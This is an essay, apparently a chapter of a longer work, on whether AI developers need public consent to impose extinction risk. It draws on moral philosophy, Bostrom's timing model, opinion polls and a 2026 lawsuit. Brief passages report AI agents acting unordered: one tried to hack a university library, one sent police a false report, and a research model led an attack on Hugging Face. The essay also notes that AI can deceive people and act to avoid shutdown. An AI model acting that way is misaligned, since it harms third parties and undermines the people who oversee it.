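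The first nuclear test is the closest precedent for AI, because some of its planners took seriously a small chance that it would kill everyone. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take any such chance. According to *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), he later settled on a limit of about three in a million, and calculations put the risk slightly below it. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a risk at that limit meant an expected 6,900 deaths. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right theory. An early hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the calculated force because its designers had misjudged one ingredient.

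The atmosphere could not have caught fire, but whether the test put people at risk depends on whether we judge risk by the facts or by the evidence available beforehand. *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (Zimmerman 2006) discusses a case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. Thomson held both that she ought not to have caused the death and that it was permissible to turn on the stove. Her view gives weight to facts that come out only afterwards. John Oberdiek, whose work on risk Jotwell reviews, judges a risk by the evidence available to a reasonable person who has taken care to investigate. His standard is more useful for AI, since nobody can check the outcome before deciding. The physicists did impose a risk on the whole world by that standard, and they kept it secret.

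### Why everyone's consent is too much to ask

A doctor may not operate on a competent adult who refuses. If one person's refusal could also block a public project, very few would go ahead. Suppose a town of 10,000 people wants a bypass, and each resident is 99.9% likely to agree to the extra traffic at its junctions. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about one in 22,000. A veto would also impose a loss on the residents who needed the bypass, who never agreed to go without it.

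Häggström cites Hansson's version of this dilemma. Giving every individual a veto would in effect prohibit projects that affect many people, but a procedure without a veto can't properly be called "informed consent", because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Philosophers who believe people have a right not to have risks imposed on them face the same difficulty, which *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* calls the "Paralysis Problem". The paper examines two possible solutions: the right could apply only above some level of risk, or people could be allowed to infringe it as long as they paid compensation.

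A rule that allows people to impose any risk below a set threshold would permit everyday acts that slightly endanger others, such as making toast, and forbid playing Russian roulette with other people. By itself the rule is too lenient, since it would let a man fire a gun at passers-by for fun if only one of its billion chambers were loaded. It also doesn't account for how small risks add up over many AI releases.

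Compensation has a longer history in philosophy. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treats a person's rights as a boundary and asks whether others may cross it if they pay for the damage. He objected to allowing this in general because people would fear assault even if they were sure of being paid afterwards. He also objected that a payment that only makes up for the harm gives victims no share of the gain, which they could have bargained for if the other party had needed to ask first. But Nozick thought that banning every risky act would be too strict. He would let society forbid some dangerous activities if it compensates those whom the ban seriously disadvantages, such as people with epilepsy who are barred from driving. He used the same reasoning to defend the state. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, he thought people who enforce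 their own rights endanger their neighbours, so the dominant protection agency may stop them but has to compensate them.

A developer could in principle pay people for bearing a risk of human extinction, but only in advance, because nobody would be left afterwards to pay or be paid. Polborn mentions $10 million as a possible value for a life, based on the extra wages people want for dangerous jobs. At that price, each person would receive $100,000 for a 1% risk of death, and paying eight billion people would cost $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. A risk of one in a million would cost $10 per person, or $80 billion in total, which the largest technology companies could afford. The real price would be lower because workers in poor countries accept less money for the same danger, but this reflects their poverty more than the value of their lives.

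T. M. Scanlon proposed a test that doesn't involve money. As Torres (2025) explains in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, an act is wrong, roughly, if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. It would be unreasonable to reject a principle that allows careful driving, because a ban would burden everyone heavily. For Scanlon, a low probability of harm doesn't weaken the victim's complaint, but it does affect how much care others have to take. A healthy 20-year-old who is already content with life has an obvious reason to reject a principle that lets a company impose a 10% risk of death on everyone whenever it expects great benefits.

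The principle also fails Hansson's test. If AI killed everyone, a farmer in Malawi and a shareholder in San Francisco would both die, but the farmer imposes no comparable risk on the shareholder and would probably gain far less if all went well. Sharing the profits with her and giving her a say would make the exchange fairer. The first premise is therefore defensible if it requires a justification that each person could accept, rather than each person's actual agreement.

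### Is the risk serious?

Someone who thinks AI poses almost no danger of catastrophe will reject the second premise. Torres, a philosopher who is sceptical of predictions of doom, notes that estimates of the danger vary widely. Toby Ord gives about a one-in-ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century, while Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the chance of annihilation above 95%. Torres adds that more details make a story about the future more believable but less likely to come true. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, has an 11% chance of happening as told.

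A sceptic who doubts that AI will kill almost all humans has to think that the combined probability of all the ways it could happen is low. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts these ways by who intends the deaths: states, other institutions, individuals, the AI itself or nobody. In its example of the last kind, robots take over most jobs and gain legal rights and votes. Solar panels then replace farms, because machines need electricity rather than food, and most people starve. Showing that AI systems won't hate us wouldn't rule this out.

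The taxonomy sorts the ways AI could kill everyone into five kinds, but doesn't estimate how likely they are. If each kind had a 1% chance of happening first, the total risk would be 5%. At one in 100,000 each, the total would be 0.005%, which many people would call tolerable.

When experts disagree this much, a developer can't rely only on the most reassuring ones. If an airline's engineers disagreed about whether a plane was fit to fly, the airline would be reckless to fly it because some of them thought it was safe. A chief executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, as Amodei did, can't use the sceptics' opinion as a defence, because he doesn't share it. A developer who has investigated properly and honestly thinks the danger is negligible has a better excuse, though he may still be wrong.

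The second premise needs narrowing, because a customer-service chatbot built on last year's model doesn't threaten the farmer in Malawi. The premise is most plausible for the attempt to build superintelligence, and for training and testing any system that its developer might not be able to control.

### Have people already agreed?

The third premise is literally true, since tens of thousands of people have signed a statement calling for a ban. Nor does using a chatbot imply consent to a risk of extinction. Defenders of the companies could argue that most people have agreed tacitly, because hundreds of millions use chatbots and accept the terms of service. But someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email has agreed only to use a product, and people who have never used one haven't agreed even to that.

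Continuing to live in a country that allows AI development is weak evidence that someone consents to its risks. In 1748, David Hume objected to the similar claim that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, although he could leave only by jumping into the sea. The objection is stronger for superintelligence, because no one could escape it by moving to another country.

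Another reply is that people would agree if they understood what was on offer. Doctors treat unconscious patients on this basis, because they can't ask them and have good reason to think that most would want treatment. But most of the people at risk from AI can be asked, and it's very doubtful that they would agree. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström guesses that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but the burden of proof is on a company that relies on the public's hypothetical agreement.

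### The people who would die waiting

The best case for a special justification is that delay also harms people who haven't agreed to it. Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who did much to make human extinction a subject of academic study, makes this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and that a superintelligence that shared human goals might cure both. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition rather than to Russian roulette.

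His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. With superintelligent medicine, they would face only the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, at any age, and would live about 1,400 more years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below 97%. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

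Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the danger. Let *p* be the current chance that a launch would kill everyone, and let research reduce it at a yearly rate *r*. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful one. Waiting reduces the risk by *rp* per year, but a fraction *m*<sub>0</sub> of the population dies each year, and each of those people loses a 1 − *p* chance of a very long life. If we also count the small value of the time spent waiting, the gains and losses balance when *p* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*). Below that level of risk, launching is better by this calculation.

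Bostrom sets *m*<sub>0</sub> at 2.5%, which fits a remaining life expectancy of 40 years if the death rate never changes. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or only about 0.8% of the people alive. The death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, so 2.5% may be a fair average over decades, but it exaggerates the cost of a short delay. The difference has a large effect on the risk at which the formula favours launching:

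| Yearly fall in risk from safety research | If 2.5% of people die each year | If 0.8% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 12% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 20% | 10% | 3% |

Häggström's taxi passengers would refuse to gamble at even the lower figures. Bostrom's more elaborate versions also allow for people who care less about the distant future, or who wouldn't stake their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. These adjustments usually favor waiting longer, but rarely decades longer. He concludes that it may be best to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, while researchers study the actual system. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

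Häggström's main objection is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also objected that in real surgery the patient decides. A surgeon who operated on a whole city because the average resident would live longer would be a criminal, even if her arithmetic was right. The residents would also have different interests, and Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

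That objection also applies to delay, because the dying patient can't opt out of a delay any more than the 20-year-old can opt out of a launch. If lack of consent were decisive, it would rule out both courses. But the patient is asking for help, while the 20-year-old is asking others not to endanger her, and most people think the second claim is stronger. An ambulance may break the speed limit to save a patient, even though this slightly endangers everyone on the road, but it may not drive through a crowded playground. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction might be like speeding, but a 10% risk is much more like driving through the playground.

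Philosophers who judge acts only by their results will reject this distinction and may side with Bostrom. But counting deaths doesn't clearly favour haste, because nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. The delay would lead to at most 62 million deaths, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of killing all eight billion people by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

Bostrom also grants that medical breakthroughs could come from specialised or less advanced AI. If so, a government could stop the race to superintelligence and still try to save many of the same patients. Nozick's principle suggests the government would owe them that effort, because its ban would deprive them of a possible cure.

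Someone persuaded by the medical case should still worry about who makes the decision. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than that. An ageing billionaire who would own part of the technology has more to gain from an early launch than almost anyone else whose life he would be risking.

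### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations, who can't consent to a launch or a delay, out of his paper. Including them greatly weakens the case for haste. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, a year's delay shortens the time in which future people could enjoy the technology by about a millionth. For their sake, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about one in a million. Bostrom argued in 2003 that such reasoning could justify even very long delays.

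But it isn't clear that people who never come to exist lose anything. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls "equivalence views", extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths the process involves. On "further-loss views", the absence of later generations is an additional loss, possibly a vastly greater one. Torres holds an equivalence view. Scanlon's test supports a similar conclusion, because a person who never exists can't reject a principle. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Torres quotes, concludes that under this test extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on people alive now.

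An AI catastrophe would kill people alive now, so it would be wrong even on an equivalence view. The argument from consent therefore doesn't depend on counting future people. Including them makes the argument stronger, but anyone who relies on them has to defend a disputed theory about the value of lives that may never begin.

Later generations have a stronger complaint about disasters that people survive. If machines or a small group took permanent control of the world, people born afterwards would live under an arrangement they could neither choose nor undo. A guardian who manages a child's money avoids irreversible gambles with it, and the same caution seems right here. This caution favours delay, since a later generation can still build what this one postpones. However, Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban, which would also take the choice away from later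 generations.

### What is left of the argument

Unanimous consent can't be the standard, because it would forbid both building AI and stopping it. A weaker standard is defensible, under which developers wrong people by building systems that, on a reasonable reading of the evidence, have a serious chance of killing them, if those people get no fair return for the risk and had no part in any decision that could have stopped the project. Häggström asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". Other procedures might be enough, but a decision by a company's board alone is not.

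This version would permit a frontier AI system whose risk was tiny, and it might permit a larger risk that an informed public had accepted for the sake of medicine. It also gives governments a reason to intervene. Doody describes a similar defence of pandemic lockdowns: if citizens have a right not to face a significant risk of grievous harm, the state may use force to protect them from it.

### "Someone else would do it"

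Many developers could accept all this and carry on. Häggström lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the likely reasons why executives who talk openly about extinction keep building AI. He quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". If the technology is coming anyway, each developer can regard the danger as a fact about the world rather than something it is doing to people.

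Sometimes the defence is partly true. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 20% with a certain company in the race and 19% without it. The company is then responsible for one percentage point of risk rather than twenty. With eight billion people alive, that is still 80 million expected deaths, so the defence reduces the company's responsibility but doesn't remove it. If the company is more careful than whoever would take its place, its presence might lower the risk. But it would need to show that it is more careful, which every company in the race believes about itself.

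Even a company that made no difference to the risk would not be clearly innocent. If ten soldiers in a firing squad shoot a prisoner at the same moment, each can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died without his own shot. If that excused each soldier, nobody would be responsible for the death.

In Polborn's model, the excuse that rivals will race anyway can make itself true. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of beating the others, but the risk of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone has chosen. If a developer expects a rival to drop every restriction, keeping its own would put it behind without making the world safer. Every developer dropping all restrictions is therefore always a stable outcome. As in a stag hunt, safer outcomes can be stable too, if no developer wants to win badly enough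 to loosen its restrictions further than the others. If developers choose one after another and can see the previous choice, only the safest of these outcomes remains stable. A leader that uses the excuse may therefore be giving up influence it has over its rivals.

The model also probably makes restraint look more futile than it is. In the two-developer game, the chance of catastrophe still fell from 20% to 15.5% when only one developer took care.

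The "someone else" is often a company founded for the same reason. Häggström recounts that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and then xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each new company gave the others another rival to cite. A developer that sincerely regretted this competition would at least want rules that stopped everyone, itself included, and would be ready to stop once the rival it feared had dropped out.

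Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany would not, the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

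## How people can agree to AI or refuse it

Joseph Rotblat refused to keep working on the atomic bomb, and the project continued without him. Most people have even less influence over AI because they don't work for a developer and so can't resign in protest. They can permit or stop the technology only by acting together, through a procedure that binds the companies. Individuals can also decide whether to use AI at work, though that choice is often less free than it looks.

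### What would count as public buy-in

The Statement on Superintelligence asks for "strong public buy-in" but doesn't name a procedure for establishing it. The cheapest procedure would be an opinion poll. A pollster can question a representative sample within a week, but many respondents will never have thought about the subject, and no one has to act on the result if they say no.

Voters can influence AI policy through elections, but each vote covers dozens of issues. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the Democrats won back control of Congress in November 2026 and that they stress the need to regulate AI. Some people will have voted for them because of AI and others because of food prices, and the vote totals don't separate the two.

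A law is specific and binding, and a later parliament can repeal it. But legislators may know little more about AI than their voters do, and they hear from lobbyists far more often.

A citizens' assembly deals better with people's lack of knowledge, because its members have time to question experts before making a recommendation. Organisers choose the members by lot from ordinary people. In 2017, after careful study, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended relaxing the country's near-total ban on abortion. The wider public had the chance to reject the change in a referendum the next year, and about two-thirds of voters supported it.

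That sequence looks like the best model for AI, because agreement means little unless people know what they are agreeing to and could have said no. No country has tried it yet, so the main evidence of what people want comes from polls, most of them American.

### What the polls found

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll that the Future of Life Institute published alongside its statement, surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" that included supporters' expectations of enormous benefits, critics' warnings of extreme risks, and the view of many researchers that such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. 64% thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that nobody should do so before confirming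 that it can be controlled and made safe.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) contrasts that 64% with the 5% who support "the status quo". But the 5% are only the people who wanted development "as quickly as possible". About 11% more wanted it to go ahead through normal business processes, which is arguably closer to the status quo. The fairer comparison is 64% against the two groups' combined 16%, which is still four to one. Max Tegmark went further in Hardin's press release, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes the 11% who wanted normal business processes and another 16% who weren't sure, whom the pollsters classed as ambiguous.

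The 64% also combines two groups that want different things. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said never and 34% would accept superhuman AI once someone had confirmed it was safe. If scientists reached a consensus that it was safe, opposition could drop from 64% to 30% without anyone changing their mind. Perhaps two-thirds of Americans would then accept superintelligence, while nearly a third would still want it never to exist. The people who wrote the statement would have to decide whether that was strong buy-in.

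Other polls asked about less drastic measures. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 US adults from July and August 2025. The question began "Some experts have proposed", which may have made the pause sound more respectable. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters, whom the institute recruited from opt-in online panels and questioned on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its margin of error is 4.2 points. Most of its questions made people choose between two policies, which shows how much the answer depends on the alternative:

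| Survey | Position | For | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | No superhuman AI, ever or until it is safe | 64% | 16% |
| Verasight | A temporary pause until regulation is stronger | 67% | 16% |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban on more powerful AI, rather than no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban on more powerful AI, rather than mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
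| AI Policy Institute | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 82% | 8% |

Among the same voters, support for a ban was 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative they were offered. Many of them evidently prefer a ban to doing nothing, but would rather have standards than a ban. The institute found a similar effect when it asked about local data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. With the ban worded identically both times, 57% chose it over data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% chose it over data centres with safeguards. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 US citizens in early 2026 about new data centres in their area, with neutral as a possible answer, 49% were opposed and 21% in favour.

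The 82% comes from asking people whether they agreed or disagreed with a single statement. People tend to agree with a sensible-sounding statement when nobody gives them the case against it, so the figure probably overstates how firmly they hold the view. People could also agree with the statement and still prefer standards to a ban, because the ban covered everything more powerful than today's systems, while the statement covered only AI smarter than humans.

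Unregulated development lost in every one of these surveys. It lost by 78% to 8% when the alternative was mandatory standards, which majorities of both Democrats and Republicans preferred. The polls are therefore good evidence that Americans don't accept AI development without binding rules. They are much weaker evidence that Americans want a ban, because many people seem to support one only when they aren't offered a middle option.

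### When the public wrote a chatbot's rules

Pollsters choose both the questions and the possible answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, instead asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, using an online tool called Polis. The participants submitted 1,127 proposals and cast more than 38,000 votes.

The organisers removed duplicates and kept the suggestions that had support across groups with different opinions. They turned these into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses during training to judge its own answers. About half of it overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on making the chatbot accessible to disabled people. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally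 well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

So ordinary people can quickly write workable rules for a chatbot. But Anthropic didn't ask them whether to build the next model, how capable to make it or when to release it. The organisers also decided which suggestions were usable, and the company was free to ignore the result. It later added one principle based on the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution of the Claude models it sells. The participants could influence how the chatbot talked to people only as far as Anthropic allowed, and they couldn't refuse the chatbot itself.

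### Borders, speed and secrecy

The people at risk from superintelligence live all over the world, but only nations hold binding votes. American adults make up about 3% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American referendum would leave out nearly everyone affected. Polls and citizens' assemblies could include people from many countries, but neither can bind a company in California.

AI also develops faster than legislatures work. The AI Policy Institute notes that the length of task that AI systems can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. Even at the slower rate, task length would grow elevenfold in the two years between congressional elections. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, and legislators had to add rules for such general-purpose models to the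 law while negotiating it. The law came into force in August 2024. Lawmakers can write rules for abilities that no system has yet, but then voters have to approve something they have never seen.

Developers also know far more than voters about what they are building. In July 2026 nobody could have voted on the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never released it. Bryson Gillette found some evidence that knowledge affects opinion. In its quiz on what AI could already do, 72% of high scorers opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. However, the quiz gave marks for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, which gave people who were already worried an advantage. People who called themselves advanced or expert users were more favourable to development, and 46% of them supported it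 without restrictions. It is therefore hard to predict how a better-informed public would vote.

AI companies also have an interest in what the public thinks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalls colleagues saying "We need to sell the public on AGI", according to thezvi. They worried that an angry public wouldn't let them build it. Every industry tries to win people over, but AI companies also build systems that are unusually good at persuasion.

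### AI as a persuader

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. Several of the researchers were at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

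The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human.

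In the fourth experiment, canvassers who had worked for a company that raised money for Save the Children competed with AI to raise more. Each participant could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It sent about 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were very bad at noticing false ones.

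When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the shift due to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift due to humans was no longer detectable. The participants had also volunteered for a paid study, and campaigners can't usually get a stranger to chat for 14 minutes. One conversation per voter would be unlikely to reverse a majority as large as 78% to 8%, but it could change the result of a close referendum, especially if people have several conversations in the week before the vote.

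A government could require campaign chatbots to write at human speed. That would remove their advantage in a single conversation, but a campaign could still run a million of them at once, each about as persuasive as a trained debater. Equal access to chatbots wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because AI companies can decide which positions their models will argue for, and those companies would have a large stake in a vote about AI.

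### The San Francisco lawsuit

Some opponents have gone to court instead of waiting for a vote. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Swenson reports that they want a judge to stop all five developers from developing or deploying new AI models.

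The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* is based on a California statute that forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the plaintiffs argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that harms the health or comfort of a whole community, such as polluting a river.

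Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The complaint quotes their chief executives on the end of the world and cites Anthropic's warning to investors two days earlier that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also lists attacks that AI agents carried out without anyone ordering them to. One agent tried to hack a university's digital library, and another sent the Philadelphia police a false report. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* also quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who objects that companies "are now handing over AI research and development to AI itself".

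The plaintiffs must first show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, a private party using this statute must have lost money or property. The nonprofits argue that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, and in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association. The plaintiffs must then persuade a judge that a nuisance exists. The incidents so far have done limited damage, and the catastrophe that would justify stopping five companies hasn't happened. A judge might find it easier to order something narrower, such as outside supervision.

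Florida has asked for roughly that. It sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children, and in September it asked the court to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. In October eight more states sued OpenAI, seeking penalties and an order against self-improving models that the company can't show to be aligned with human values. OpenAI replied to Florida that policy should cover "the entire AI industry – not just one company". OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but an order against one developer would indeed send business to its rivals. The San Francisco plaintiffs partly avoid this problem by suing five developers at once, though an order against those five wouldn't bind a developer in China.

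When the nonprofits filed their suit, Meta declined to comment and the other four companies didn't immediately respond. If the nonprofits won, the public would get a real refusal, which a poll can't provide. But four organisations and one judge would be deciding for everybody, including people who want the medicine that AI might produce.

### When refusing to use AI costs too much

People who have no say over how companies develop AI might still hope to keep it out of their working lives. Many largely avoided it in 2025, when Bryson Gillette found that 44% of US adults had used AI tools little or not at all. Whether people who do use these tools do so by choice depends on what would have happened if they had refused.

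The philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues that a choice isn't voluntary if a person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative. A programmer who loves AI tools uses them voluntarily even if her boss insists on them, since she would use them anyway. A colleague who hates them still has a choice if he would lose only a small bonus by refusing, but he has little choice if he would lose his job, and with it his home or his health insurance.

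Workers can lose the choice to refuse AI even if nobody threatens them. Suppose ten clerks each process 10 files a day, and AI lets a clerk process 15. Their manager has no opinion about AI but dismisses anyone who falls more than 25% below the average. If six clerks start using AI, the average rises to 13, and the four who refuse are 23% below it and keep their jobs. If a seventh starts, the average rises to 13.5, and the other three are 26% below it. The first seven chose freely, but their combined output means the other three can no longer refuse AI and keep their jobs.

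Competition does much the same to firms. Suppose a translation agency charges £100 for a job that costs it £90, and its rivals use AI to cut their costs to £60 and their price to £80. If the agency matches that price without using AI, it loses £10 on every job. It may find customers who will pay extra for human work, as some makers of handmade furniture do, but if it doesn't, it has to adopt AI or close. An owner with savings may be able to bear closing, but it is usually harder on the translators, who had no say in the decision.

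Some employers openly pressure their staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shop company Shopify, told his staff that he expected all of them to use AI and that it would count in their performance reviews. That August Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had given his engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools and had fired some who had no good reason for not doing so. Other employers only set an output target. The firm where He and colleagues studied 802 software developers required output to double. A formal right to avoid AI may be of little use to an employee who has to produce twice as much.

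Surveys show unease about AI at work but don't measure coercion. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 41% of employed Americans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it worsened. Some may be using it reluctantly, while others may find it useful themselves but dislike its effect on society.

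Employers can reasonably reply that they have always told people which tools to use. An accountant who refused to use spreadsheets in 1995 would soon have lost her job, and few people would say that her employer had coerced her. Robert Nozick made a general version of this argument. He wrote that other people's actions always limit our options, and that if those people acted within their rights, a choice among the remaining options is still voluntary, even for a worker whose only alternative is to starve.

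The reply rebuts the charge of coercion, at least where the tool is useful and the employer keeps its contracts. The seven clerks wronged nobody by working faster. But it is strange to call the starving worker's choice voluntary, and Nozick can do so only because he is asking whether anyone violated the worker's rights. Whether people have agreed to AI is a different question. A clerk who uses AI to keep her job has shown that she needs the job, so AI companies can't count her among their supporters. The spreadsheet comparison is also weaker when employees are helping to automate their own jobs, or when every employer in the field has made the same demand.

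Workers can refuse AI with less risk to their jobs if they refuse together. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that barred studios from requiring writers to use AI, but let writers use it if the studio agreed. A writer who demanded this alone would probably have lost the job to someone willing to use AI, but the union's contract also covered the writers competing for that job. The contract left open a separate dispute about training AI on writers' scripts.

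## Ethical conduct beyond safety

Complaints like the screenwriters' worry about their scripts fall under the ethical condition, since they are not about accidents or crimes. A model trained on those scripts could work perfectly and block all criminal use, but still depend on writing that its developer took without asking.

This condition consists mostly of five duties. A developer should obtain its training data fairly, treat the people who prepare the data decently, be honest about the risks it knows of, share the gains with those who made them possible, and be able to defend its choice of whose values the model follows. People who try the finished product learn almost nothing about whether the developer has fulfilled the first four.

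### What the guidelines agree on

Many organizations have published guidelines for ethical AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 such documents, 88% of them from after 2016. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. No principle appeared in all of them, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Only six mentioned solidarity, the principle closest to a duty to share the gains. The search found no guidelines issued by an African or South American country on its own.

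These counts overstate the agreement because they include any document that mentions a principle. On transparency, some documents recommended that developers publish source code, and others that they disclose what data they used or what their systems couldn't do. Data protection offices and nonprofits were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions.

Vague principles are easy to agree on. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women would repay. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 50 men and 30 women. Some people would call that fair because the model made no mistakes, and others would call it unfair because it approved men far more often. The bank and its critics could both sign a principle of fairness and still disagree about whether the model is fair.

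Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compares AI ethics with medical ethics, which uses similar principles with more success. He thinks medicine has four advantages. Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a legal duty to serve it, whereas a developer who builds software for an insurer has no comparable duty to the people the software assesses. Doctors can also draw on a long record of good and bad practice. They have tested methods, such as ethics committees, for turning principles into decisions. And a negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, while a programmer expelled from a professional body can keep working.

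Mittelstadt also cites a review of research on codes of conduct in many kinds of organisation. The review found that having a code makes no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless the organisation enforces it and builds it into its culture.

The comparison is slightly too favorable to medicine, because doctors adopted some of their best rules only after atrocities, such as the Nazi experiments that led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. AI developers may be at an earlier stage of the same process. Mittelstadt would speed up that process by licensing the developers of high-risk systems, and by judging whole companies and their business models rather than individual programmers.

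### What has changed since 2019

Ethics work inside companies has become much more professional. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build AI. In the early studies, developers often came across biases by accident, and one organisation told its staff to respond to public calamities rather than look for problems. Since 2023, many studies have described routine tests for bias and specialist jobs. Some employees now have to document their models properly to meet their performance targets.

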